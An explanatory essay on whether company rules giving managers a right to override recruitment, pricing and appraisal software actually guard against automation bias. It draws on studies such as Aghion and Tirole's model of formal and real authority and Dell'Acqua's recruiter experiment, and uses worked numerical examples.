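# Human override rights in companies' decision rules, and whether they protect against automation bias

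## What does a right of override promise, and what is automation bias?

An override right is a rule that lets a named person reject or change what an automated system recommends or has set. Companies adopt such rules when they introduce software that filters job applications, proposes prices or rates employees, and the rules usually give a manager the final decision. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a system's output instead of checking other available evidence. It can defeat an override right because a manager who doesn't check that evidence seldom finds a reason to correct the software.

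Suppose a retail firm's rulebook contains the sentence "The department head has ultimate decision power." The firm's recruitment software screens applicants and sends each department a ranked shortlist. Its pricing software proposes new prices for several thousand products every week, and its appraisal software turns sales figures, attendance and customer ratings into a yearly score for every employee. The clause applies to all three systems and gives the department head formal authority, which is the right to decide under the rules. Real authority is effective control over what the firm decides. It depends largely on who has the information, and in this firm most of the information is in the software.

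### What companies have published

Real companies use similar wording. The consulting firm BCG tells job applicants that its AI screening tools "never make decisions or eliminate candidates" and that experienced recruiters review every application. BCG's *A Promise That Brings AI to Life Responsibly* extends the firm's commitments to performance management, staffing and training, and describes humans as "the final decision makers". Bosch's *AI code of ethics*, which covers the German engineering company's products but not its internal management, starts from the principle that humans should be "the ultimate arbiter of any AI-based decisions".

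When three senators asked about AI in its fares, the US airline Delta (2025) described the software as "a decision-support tool" and said that its analysts "oversee and fine-tune the recommendations". Decision support generally means using a system to inform a person who makes the decision.

All of these statements name who decides. BCG and Delta give no figures alongside them for how often that person departs from the software's output, so a reader cannot tell from the wording how large the human role is. Unilever, the consumer-goods company, has a policy that a human must make any decision with a significant effect on an individual's life. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Ethics at Unilever*, the committee members behind the policy quickly realised that broad policies alone would not ensure responsible development of AI.

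### Three forms of the right

"Ultimate decision power" can describe quite different working arrangements. The main difference between them is what happens when the manager does nothing.

Under a right of **approval before an output takes effect**, the hypothetical firm invites nobody to an interview until the department head has signed the shortlist. To use the right properly, the head has to consider each applicant and have something to compare the ranking with. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), gives the example of a recruiter who goes through all the scores, profiles and interview responses, also has CVs to hand, and then decides on each candidate. The legal tests depend on this kind of actual consideration. A signature alone is weak evidence of it, since signing takes the same few seconds whether or not the head has read anything.

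**The system's decision stands unless someone changes it.** The firm's new prices go live on Monday morning, and the head of pricing may alter any of them. Nobody asks the head to decide on a particular price, so the head has to notice the few, among thousands, that need changing. Bosch describes this type of arrangement, in which a system makes decisions autonomously and humans can "override at any time". Delta's letter mentions tens of millions of fares on sale at any given time, and analysts could hardly approve that many one by one.

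In **review after a complaint**, the appraisal score enters an employee's file automatically, and the department head looks at it only if the employee objects. Bosch's *In brief*, a summary of the same code, also includes this form, in which people set the parameters during design, the product makes the decisions, and those affected can appeal. After an objection, the head must reopen a result that may already have influenced a bonus or a promotion. The head also relies on someone else to spot the error first. An applicant whom the software filtered out may never learn why, and an employee with an undeservedly high score has no reason to complain.

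Any right of override gives a reviewer only part of what they need. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions as the four requirements for an effective overseer. In the hypothetical firm, causal power means that the head can strike a name off the shortlist or put one back, and epistemic access means that the head can find out whether the ranking is sound. Self-control includes staying attentive through the fortieth application, and fitting intentions include wanting to find errors. The clause grants only causal power, so the firm has to provide the rest through information, time, training and incentives. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn of an illusion of human control where an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to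 do so.

### How people misuse advice from a system

An influential definition of automation bias comes from a 1998 study of pilots by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described people using automated cues as a shortcut instead of actively searching for information. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) takes this study as a starting point. In an office, a department head might sign a shortlist ranked by software without opening the applicants' CVs. This habit does no damage when the ranking is right, but when it is wrong, two kinds of error follow.

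An *error of commission* is acting on a wrong recommendation despite other evidence that contradicts it. Suppose the pricing software recommends halving the price of a heater because a typing mistake has inflated the stock count. The warehouse report on the manager's desk shows that only a dozen heaters are left, but the manager still approves the cut.

An *error of omission* is failing to act because the system gave no warning. Suppose the appraisal software is meant to flag unusual scores, but counts an employee's parental leave as absence without raising a flag. The department head approved that leave and could see the mistake at once, but lets the score stand because no flag appeared.

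In both examples, the manager could have used evidence against the system's output, and the concept of automation bias requires such evidence. A manager who follows a wrong price without any evidence against it has made a mistake but has not shown automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues also ask whether a person in that role could obtain the evidence with reasonable effort, and they exclude errors that result from an unreasonable workload. On this view, if the hypothetical firm allows its department heads two minutes for forty applications, the firm is mainly responsible for the errors they miss. The override right has still failed, so automation bias explains only some of the ways such a clause can fail.

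People also err in the opposite direction. *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting a system's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. For example, a head of pricing might see the software misprice one product and then set every price by hand, with worse results. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) contrasts people who rely on a system too much to detect its errors with people who trust it too little, or themselves too much, and override outputs that were accurate or fair.

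*Selective adherence* is following a system's advice when it fits what one already believes or wants, and ignoring it otherwise. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc used the term alongside "automation bias" in the title of a 2022 article on public-sector decisions. In the hypothetical firm, a department head who favours graduates of one university accepts the software's high ranking of those graduates and dismisses its equally high ranking of others. This pattern is hard to spot from outside because a careful reviewer would also accept some recommendations and reject others.

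Managers differ a good deal in how readily they follow AI advice. For *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, researchers gave 140 senior US executives the same investment decision and the same AI recommendation to go ahead. Some executives refused to follow it, some weighed it against their own view, and some largely handed the decision over. Depending on their decision-making style, some invested up to 18% more than others. The study shows that people with the same final say and the same advice make different decisions, though it cannot show who used that say well, because the exercise had no correct answer.

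### Two accounts from 2026

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from more than 100 experts, defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It finds that the bias persists with new AI tools, and that evidence of it in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025. It attributes the bias to people overlooking signs of an error or thinking the system's judgement better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts is a strong predictor, and in one experiment with 2,784 participants, people corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting took extra effort. The size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. A company can change all of these, so an override right may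 work better in one department than in another.

Jovchevski and colleagues ask what is wrong with automation bias apart from its bad outcomes. Their answer depends on whether the person looked at the contrary evidence. In *weak* automation bias, the person never consults it, which amounts to negligence. In *strong* automation bias, the person has seen it, and may even have reached a correct judgement, but still defers to the system. They argue that strong bias compromises the person's autonomy. It also compromises a duty to exercise judgement when the stakes are high, because the person can justify the decision only by the system's good record, not by the facts of the case.

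They illustrate strong bias with a loan officer who believes, without much confidence, that a small-business applicant is creditworthy. A scoring system labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people with irregular gig-economy incomes, like this applicant, but follows the score anyway because it has usually been accurate.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do, however confident the person feels. An unsure person can therefore be wrong to follow a more accurate system, as in the example, where the officer knows of a specific weakness that applies to this applicant. Without such knowledge, deference is easier to defend, and they accept that it can be rational where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on tasks that people cannot verify. A manager who agrees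 with the software most of the time may therefore be doing the job well. Their distinction between weak and strong bias also matters in practice, because putting the CVs in front of a department head may help against weak bias, but a head with strong bias will read them and sign anyway.

### What it would mean for the right to protect

A clause giving humans the power to decide might protect a company's reputation or legal position, among other things. It protects against automation bias if managers use it to stop the system's wrong outputs without replacing so many right ones that the firm's decisions are worse overall than if the same software ran unchecked. Gaube and colleagues set a similar standard, appropriate reliance, in which people intervene on erroneous outputs and trust a system that is working well. In its most demanding form, their standard requires the human and the system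 together to perform better than either would alone.

Every output that comes before a manager ends in one of four ways:

| | Manager accepts | Manager overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **System is wrong** | The error gets through | A catch |
| **System is right** | The correct output stands | A false override |

Three measures follow from the table. The *catch rate* is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the human overrides. The *false override rate* is the share of its right outputs that the human overrides. The *override rate* is the share of all outputs that the human overrides. A missing warning counts as a wrong output, since the measures would otherwise leave out errors of omission. Overriding a wrong output does not always correct the error, since a manager may reject a wrong price and choose another wrong one.

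A department head who approves everything never makes a false override but never catches an error either, so the hypothetical firm reaches the same decisions it would without the clause. If the head rejects everything, every error is caught, but all the software's good work is discarded. To make the right useful, the head must be able to tell wrong outputs from right ones well enough to override the wrong ones much more often. How much more often depends on how frequently the system errs and how serious each kind of mistake is, which differs between, for example, wrongly rejecting a good applicant and wrongly keeping a heater at full price.

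Companies can calculate the override rate from their own logs. The catch rate is much harder to obtain, because someone has to establish independently which outputs were wrong, and a firm rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. The override rate is a poor substitute, because careful and careless review can produce the same rate. A department head who changes one shortlist in fifty may be carefully supervising very good software or signing almost everything unread.

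## How much has the system settled before the manager decides?

A manager can override only the outputs they see. By the time a department head receives a ranked shortlist, the firm has chosen which data to collect, and the software has removed most applicants and ranked the rest. Recruitment is easy to follow from start to finish because its stages are distinct. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), also lists it among the areas where organisations increasingly rely on automated decision-making.

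### From the application form to the shortlist

Before anyone applies, the firm or its software vendor decides what the software will measure. Suitability can't be measured directly from a form, so the software predicts a stand-in, such as how closely a CV resembles those of earlier recruits. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, describes how a score replaces merit and an eligibility threshold replaces opportunity, and argues that authority often begins with such substitutions, before any final decision.

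The stand-in that a system scores can differ considerably from what a department wants. According to *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025), LinkedIn Recruiter's recommendation algorithm learns from recruiters' decisions because it has no information on how candidates later perform in the job. A high score therefore means that recruiters tend to pick similar candidates. A department head can disagree with the score but cannot change what it measures. The head also cannot see whether a candidate has a skill that the application form didn't ask about.

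*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reports an audit of the next stage, filtering, at Barcelona Activa, the city's public economic development agency, which finds candidates for employers. A company that buys in a recruitment platform would have a similar process. An analyst turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords, searches the commercial platform TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns and sends a shortlist to the employer, who interviews and decides. The audit covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022.

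The vendor did not disclose its matching and ranking logic to the agency or the auditors. The agency did not record which candidates a search left out, how analysts chose their keywords, or why they shortlisted one person over another. An employer who makes the final decision therefore cannot find out why someone is missing from the shortlist.

No candidates aged 55 and over appeared in the pipeline, although people of that age make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, and employers could not have corrected this by interviewing more carefully. Men and women had nearly the same results overall, but for mid-salary jobs women reached the shortlist at only 79% of the rate of the best-performing group. An employer who sees one shortlist at a time would not notice such a pattern. The audit could not examine the platform's internal workings, so it is hard to say how much of this came from the software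 and how much from the analysts' own search terms.

### The applicants whom the department head never sees

Suppose the firm advertises a job and 400 people apply, of whom 40 are suitable. The software forwards 20 to the department head.

| | Suitable | Unsuitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Forwarded** | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Not forwarded** | 28 | 352 | 380 |
| **Total** | 40 | 360 | 400 |

A department head who judges every shortlisted applicant correctly rejects the 8 unsuitable ones and keeps the other 12, but cannot recover the 28 suitable people the software left out. The software made 400 determinations, one for each applicant, and the head sees 20 of them, or 5%. The software got 36 wrong (8 people it should have held back and 28 it should have forwarded), so even this perfect reviewer catches only 22% of the errors. To the head, the catch rate looks like 100%, because all 8 errors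 on the shortlist were caught.

If the firm wanted exactly 20 names, even a flawless filter would have left out 20 of the 28 suitable people this one missed. The other eight lost their places to unsuitable applicants. A random draw of 20 would have contained two suitable applicants on average, so the software is still useful. A firm with one post to fill may be satisfied with 12 good candidates. It has more reason to worry if the best people are among the 28, or if the 28 have something in common, such as their age. According to *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), a wrongly rejected candidate is gone for good, while a wrongly accepted one takes up scarce interview time and lowers the quality of the match. The head can use the right of override only to correct wrong acceptances.

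Even before firms used software, managers did not see every applicant. In the hiring data behind *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, a typical posting attracts 233 applicants. About 36 pass the initial screening, some 7 pass the first interview and around 2 receive offers, so roughly 85% of applicants don't reach an interview. At the firm in *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), human recruiters do this first screening from the online application alone. A department head there depends on the recruiters much as the head in the example depends on the software. But a head can ask a recruiter about a particular applicant, and several recruiters will probably make different mistakes, whereas a single program applies the same mistaken rule to all 400 people.

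Missing the 28 applicants is not automation bias in the sense that Jovchevski and colleagues defend, because the head has no contrary evidence within reasonable reach. Training the head to be more sceptical would not help these applicants. If the firm let the head read the rejected applications and allowed time for it, a head who never looked would be harder to excuse.

### What the head finds on the screen

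The order of the 20 names may affect whom the head chooses. *The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023) grew out of work with a company, identified only as G, whose HR officers pick suitable candidates from a hiring platform. The paper describes a realistic risk of position bias, meaning that a candidate's place in the list affects the evaluation, and studies how the initial order could influence which candidates the officer chooses. A head who starts at the top and stops after five good applications never compares the eighteenth candidate with the third. The head may read the list in any order, but after seeing the ranking they can no longer find out what they would have thought without it. At G, HR went back to the runners-up from the earlier phase if nobody got the job, so a lower place did not always rule a candidate out.

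The list also comes with a default, which is what happens if the head does nothing. In the hypothetical firm, the software invites the top eight on Friday unless the head intervenes. The head can still change the eight but did not choose the starting point, and doing nothing counts as approval.

Each name has an explanation next to it. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, assessed an AI recruitment tool for a municipality before it went into use. They treat transparency as a relation between a system and the questions a person in a given role needs answered. In their view, "Why was the candidate rejected?" is about the whole process, including the acceptance criteria and the competition, so an account of the algorithm alone cannot answer it. When a system's structure does not contain the answer, explanation tools can still produce output, which they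 call "at best approximations and at worst misleading". A department head might read that an applicant scored 82 because of "relevant experience" without learning who fell just below the cut-off or why it was set there.

Time limits what the head can do with all this. *Hiring as Exploration* cites a 2024 finding by Lerner that recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé. At that speed, 20 applications take about ten minutes and all 400 take nearly three and a half hours. The firm bought the software to save those hours, and a head who reads every application loses that saving. The 31-second median also shows that review without software was often hasty.

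Overriding the system also takes more effort than accepting its choice. A manager can accept the list with one click, but replacing a name means writing a justification, searching the rejected applications and perhaps delaying the interviews. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues report, this kind of effort put people off correcting errors. Some overrides also come too late to undo much. For example, a head of pricing who corrects Monday's price on Wednesday cannot reverse two days of sales.

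### Choosing from someone else's proposal

Political scientists have studied a similar limit on choice as agenda control, the power to decide which options others vote on. In a 1978 article in *Public Choice*, Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal modelled a public agency that proposes a budget to voters, who can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fixed fallback level.

Suppose the deciding voter wants a budget of 50, dislikes going over or under by the same amount equally, and gets a fallback budget of 20 if they reject the proposal. The voter will accept anything up to 80, which is as far from 50 as 20 is. An agency that wants to spend as much as possible could therefore get almost 80, or almost 100 if the fallback were zero. The voter can veto the proposal but still ends up far from 50, and the veto protects them less as the fallback gets worse.

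If the department head rejects the shortlist, the post stays empty for another two months. A mediocre candidate is better than that, so the head may approve a shortlist knowing it is weak. Software has no interests of its own and doesn't exploit this fallback as an agency might, but the head's choice is just as narrow. The HR office that sets the cut-off, or a vendor whose contract depends on acceptance figures, may well have an interest in the outcome.

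A right to change the output gives a manager more control here than a right to reject it. A head of pricing can type in any price, but a department head who can only strike names off a list must choose from the candidates already on it. Even a right to add names is of little use without access to the other 380 applications. *Is Strategic Decision-Making Still Human?* (Okeke and Abel, 2026), a review that has not been peer reviewed, argues similarly that in company strategy, power lies in the earlier filtering of alternatives as well as in the final choice.

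### Several stages and one final decision

If software removes 380 people and a manager chooses among the remaining 20, who made the decision, and when, is unclear. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021) examines how Article 22 applies to such multi-stage profiling. Human involvement late in a process can take the whole process outside the rule.

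They raise five complications, all of which arise with the 400 applicants. First, a process may have adequate human input overall but settle some people's cases automatically, as happens to the 380. Second, it is unclear whether the decision is made when a score falls below the cut-off or when the head signs, a question that the EU's highest court later took up in its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores. Third, it is unclear whether a step is "significant" because of what it could do to anyone or only because of what it did to a particular person. The filter could deny any applicant the job but does so only to those it rejects. Fourth, early automation can rule out some outcomes whatever the human does later. Fifth, focusing on the last step may distract from the importance of the earlier ones.

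Binns and Veale expect courts and regulators to struggle to reach clear, fair and consistent interpretations in many realistic cases. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed their article for the legal journal Jotwell in 2022, thought the last complication was perhaps the most significant, because earlier automated decisions shape the choices open to whoever makes the final one. She also connected the argument with automation bias, and thought that presorting in largely invisible back-end systems may deprive people of the human judgement the law is meant to give them.

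At the far end of this range is what Ben Wagner called *quasi-automation* in his 2019 article *Liable, but Not in Control?*: a process that is automated in all but name, with a person included as a rubber stamp. How close a company comes to it depends on where in the process it puts the tool. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) compares three ways of adding one to high-volume recruitment:

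- **Soft pre-screening.** The tool's outputs do not influence later decisions, which limits the harm from any automation bias. Recruiters may still come to over-rely on the early filtering or neglect borderline exclusions.
- **Double evaluation.** Recruiters and the tool assess candidates side by side. The firm gets more information, but it becomes less clear how the two assessments combine, and the tool's output may colour the recruiters' judgement.
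- **Maximal integration.** The tool replaces the interviews, and recruiters make their final selection from a list that automation alone has produced. Oversight survives in name, and bias can fully affect the outcome, especially under pressure.

### Formal and real authority

In the cases so far, the manager lacked access to options or evidence. But managers also approve proposals they could have investigated. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives a well-known economic explanation. People with the right to decide often control very little. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. The paper attributes this to who has the information.

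In their model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) can carry out one of several projects, which look identical until somebody investigates. At least one is bad enough that neither person wants to pick blindly. The principal puts effort into finding out and succeeds with probability *E*, while the agent succeeds with probability *e*. If the principal succeeds, she picks her favourite project, which is worth *B* to her. If only the agent succeeds, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. In the simplest version of the model, his proposal suits her with probability *a* and is otherwise worth nothing. If neither succeeds, they do nothing.

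Effort has a cost, *g(E)*, so the principal's expected payoff is

*EB + (1 − E)eaB − g(E)*

She increases her effort until a little more of it costs as much as it brings in:

*g′(E) = B(1 − ae)*

The right-hand side is her gain from being informed. Without information of her own, she can still expect *aeB* from the agent's proposals, so finding out for herself adds only *B* − *aeB*. This gain shrinks as the agent gets better, so she investigates less.

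As an example, assume that effort costs *BE²/2*, so her best effort is *E = 1 − ae*, and that nine in ten of the agent's proposals suit her (*a* = 0.9). The table compares an agent who is informed half the time with one informed 90% of the time.

| | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Principal is informed, *E* | 55% | 19% |
| Agent's proposal decides, *(1 − E)e* | 23% | 73% |
| Unsuitable proposal goes through, *(1 − E)e(1 − a)* | 2% | 7% |
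| Neither is informed | 23% | 8% |
| Principal's payoff after effort costs | 0.60*B* | 0.83*B* |

Her formal authority is the same in both columns, but the agent's real authority has more than tripled. In this model her catch rate equals *E*, so it falls from 55% to 19%. She is still better off with the stronger agent. Had she kept checking as hard as before, she would have stopped more unsuitable proposals but ended up with only 0.76*B*, because the burden of the extra checking outweighs its benefit. Compared with approving everything unread, the right to check and overrule adds 0.15*B* with the weaker agent but only about 0.02*B* with the stronger one.

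The condition for *g′(E)* comes from the paper, but the quadratic cost is only an illustration. Aghion and Tirole assume that complete certainty is prohibitively expensive, which a quadratic cost does not capture, but the results above stay well short of certainty. They also let the agent choose *e*, and he makes less effort when he expects the principal to interfere. The table instead treats *e* as something a company sets, as it does when it buys better software.

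Two of their extensions match steps in the recruitment process. When delay is expensive, the principal investigates only briefly, and if she trusts the agent enough, she approves without checking. When the agent may go ahead without approval, she steps in only if the loss is bigger than the cost of reversing the decision. They call this contingent delegation, and it describes the head of pricing whose new prices go live automatically. That manager may knowingly leave small errors alone.

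### Where software differs from a subordinate

In the model, an agent who has learned nothing says so and recommends doing nothing. But unless its makers have built in a way to abstain, ranking software usually returns a list even when it has little evidence, so the department head cannot tell a well-founded ranking from a guess.

The principal's investigation also covers more than the head's. When it succeeds, she learns the value of every project, including those the agent never mentioned. Studying the 20 applications tells the head nothing about the other 380, so in this respect the model overstates the value of the right of override.

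Supervision affects people and software differently, too. In the model, a principal with less time to check loses control, but her agent shows more initiative because he expects less interference. Software works no harder when its users leave it alone, so a company that overloads its managers cannot count on the same benefit. Finally, the principal knows how good her agent is and how far his interests match hers, while a manager may know only what the vendor says about the software.

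*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a principal who gives a decision either to a human agent or to an AI. The AI's choices fit the principal's wishes better, but the human needs a reason to find out what each option is worth. If the principal wants the human to make that effort, she is more likely to give the human the authority, to invest less in the AI's reliability and to adopt an AI that may be biased.

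In this version, the department head is the agent and the company is the principal. A company that wants its department heads to keep reading applications may therefore have a reason to choose less reliable software than the best available. This result is theoretical and depends on how strongly people's effort responds to the quality of the AI. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua later examined that response in an experiment with recruiters.

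### When deferring is reasonable

The principal in the model has good reason to approve proposals, because she has no information of her own and might pick something worse. A manager who follows a better-informed system can defend the habit in the same way, and in that case it should not be called a bias.

A manager can have a strong statistical reason to defer to the software. Suppose the software is right about 90% of applicants and a department head, working alone, is right about 70%. If each judges applicants only as "suitable" or "unsuitable" and their errors are independent, they will disagree about 34% of applicants. A head who overrode the software every time they disagreed would be wrong in about 79% of those cases.

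The defence depends on knowing how accurate the software is for the case at hand. Suppose the software is right about only half of the applicants who have changed careers, while the head is right about 70% of them. The head should then be right in 70% of their disagreements about this group, and following the software would be a mistake that its overall accuracy hides. Without accuracy figures by type of applicant, a head cannot tell such groups from those where the software is more accurate. A head at Barcelona Activa would be in that position, since the organisation does not systematically collect data on what happens to candidates after the shortlist.

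When deferring to the system is entirely reasonable, the manager isn't biased, but that doesn't make the override right protective. The principal in the right-hand column of the table reasons correctly and still lets through 81% of the unsuitable proposals. She also weighs only her own gains and costs. Aghion and Tirole find that a principal supervises more when she has more at stake, and a department head usually has more at stake in a bad hire than in a good applicant the firm rejected. The head may have to work with the bad hire for years, but will probably never hear of the 28 suitable people the software held back.

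## Do people with the final say catch the system's mistakes?

A department head can't consider applicants who never reach the shortlist, but could in principle catch every error on it. Firms can seldom measure whether heads do this. Experimenters therefore plant errors or use cases with known outcomes, then count how many wrong and how many right outputs people override.

In the experiments below, people had the final say over a system's output. They missed many of the system's errors, and in several experiments they also rejected much of its correct advice.

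### Students with an automated co-pilot

Research on automation bias still cites an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, details what appears to be the same study.

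Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that was meant to announce each event and tell them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

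Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events (errors of omission). When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though an instrument they knew to be reliable contradicted it (errors of commission). Only one student with the aid followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. Across both kinds of error, students caught about 47% of the aid's mistakes.

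Too much faith in the aid doesn't explain these results very well. The students failed to check the aid even though they underrated it, estimating on average that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. They got 11 more right on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. If accuracy on each kind of event had stayed the same, the aid would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about one event in five.

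Trained professionals made similar mistakes. Aviation Today also reports a simulation in which pilots received a false engine-fire warning. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

The flight experiments show that people can overlook evidence in front of them when a machine is also monitoring it. They are weak evidence of how often this happens in an office, because a department head reading applications works in calmer conditions than a student operating a joystick.

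### Recruiters with better and worse software

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua studied this question in hiring. He recruited 181 freelance HR professionals through an online platform and paid their usual hourly rates, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He advertised the task as ordinary work for a client. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering post and decided whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. He built the applications from an OECD survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answer for every candidate.

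He randomly gave the recruiters one of three programs or none. One program was right about 75% of the time, another about 85%, and the third was a benchmark that was almost never wrong. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their program was. They judged the first four applications alone and the next eight with the program, and after each of these twelve they learned whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications.

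The experiment was based on a theoretical argument by Athey and colleagues that better software gives people less reason to make an effort. In Dell'Acqua's own model, a recruiter sees the software's signal about a candidate and can either act on it or make the effort to find out the truth. She investigates only when the signal leaves her unsure. If the software is useless, she is always unsure, so she always investigates and is always right. If it is perfect, she is right without investigating. Between these extremes she sometimes trusts a wrong signal, so her accuracy first falls and then rises as the software improves.

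The recruiters' effort changed roughly as the model predicts. Those without software spent about 20 seconds on each application, those with the 75% program about 30, and those with the 85% program about 19. But the groups hardly differed in how often they clicked to open parts of an application, so the evidence on effort comes mainly from the time they spent.

The paper is best known for claiming that recruiters with the better program made worse judgements, but this result depends on how accuracy is measured. Dell'Acqua combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence to make a ten-point scale. Recruiters with the weaker program scored about 0.2 points higher on that scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance. When only the decision whether to interview is counted, recruiters with the weaker program were right 75.4% of the time, against 74.4% for those with the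 better program, a gap that chance could easily produce.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post on the experiment, points out that the better program was right 85% of the time on its own, while the recruiters who used it were right about 74% of the time. They would have done better if they had always followed it. Collins also doubts that the headline result would replicate. The instructions for the two programs differed in tone as well as in stated accuracy ("very well" and "a few mistakes" versus "well" and "some mistakes"), and he suspects that people seldom react to the difference between 75% and 85%.

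The paper's figures also allow a rough estimate of the catch rate. Suppose the program is right in a share *A* of cases, the recruiters' catch rate is *c* and their false override rate is *f*. Because the decision is a simple yes or no, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces a right decision. This gives two equations:

*share of right decisions = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)c*

*share of recommendations followed = A(1 − f) + (1 − A)(1 − c)*

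Dell'Acqua reports everything here except *c* and *f*, so one can solve for them.

| | 75% program | 85% program |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that recruiters followed | 53% | 74% |
| Catch rate, *c* (calculated) | about 95% | about 52% |
| False override rate, *f* (calculated) | about 31% | about 22% |
| Recruiters' decisions that were right | 75% | 74% |

These figures are approximate because the program's accuracy is a round number and the other inputs are estimates. A catch rate of 95% seems too high for recruiters who were right only 72% of the time without software. The direction of the difference is more believable. Recruiters with the weaker program caught more of its errors but also rejected more of its good recommendations, and the two effects cancelled out.

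Overrides improve on the program only if they remove more errors than they add. This means *(1 − A)c* must be greater than *Af*, where *A* is the program's accuracy, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false override rate. If the program is right 85% of the time, the catch rate must be more than 5.7 times the false override rate. The recruiters' catch rate was about 2.4 times their false override rate. The required ratio rises as software becomes more accurate, so the people overseeing it have to choose their overrides much more carefully to improve on its decisions.

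Recruiters overrode even the near-perfect benchmark about 15% of the time, and nearly all those overrides were mistakes. The benchmark raised accuracy by 17 percentage points for less experienced recruiters but by only 11 for experienced ones. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced recruiters thinking more independently, which helps when the software is weak and hurts when it is excellent. His model leaves out the harm, because it assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the right answer.

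### When the advice discriminates

A system can predict performance well and still treat a group of applicants unfairly. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, presented at a conference in 2024, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct this unfairness. Most of the team work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service.

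The researchers began with 528 people in Italy and Germany, who added up numbers for five minutes and then played a game in which they could repay or keep money that someone had lent them. They used the results to train AI models that predicted who would be a productive worker or a reliable borrower. The "generic" version took gender and nationality into account. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version left out both.

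In the summer of 2023, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each made twelve choices between two applicants, with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told participants who had the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the preference for Germans. The professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, so the warning seems to have made little difference.

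Yet they didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But advice that leans the same way in every case can shift the overall result even if people often reject it, and here it turned a preference for women into a preference for men. A company that looked at its override rate would nevertheless have concluded that its staff were thinking for themselves.

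Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had. On average, those with AI earned no more than those without. The AI's advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants on which to test the models.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Their analysis gives only limited support to their further claim that people followed the generic AI more when its preferences matched their own, a pattern that resembles selective adherence. Participants' stated preferences influenced whom they picked equally strongly whether they had a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI. The simplest reading is that people added the AI's grade to whatever they already preferred.

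The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants and held workshops with them. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override. They also complained that nobody told them whether a decision had turned out well, which made it hard to judge either the AI or themselves.

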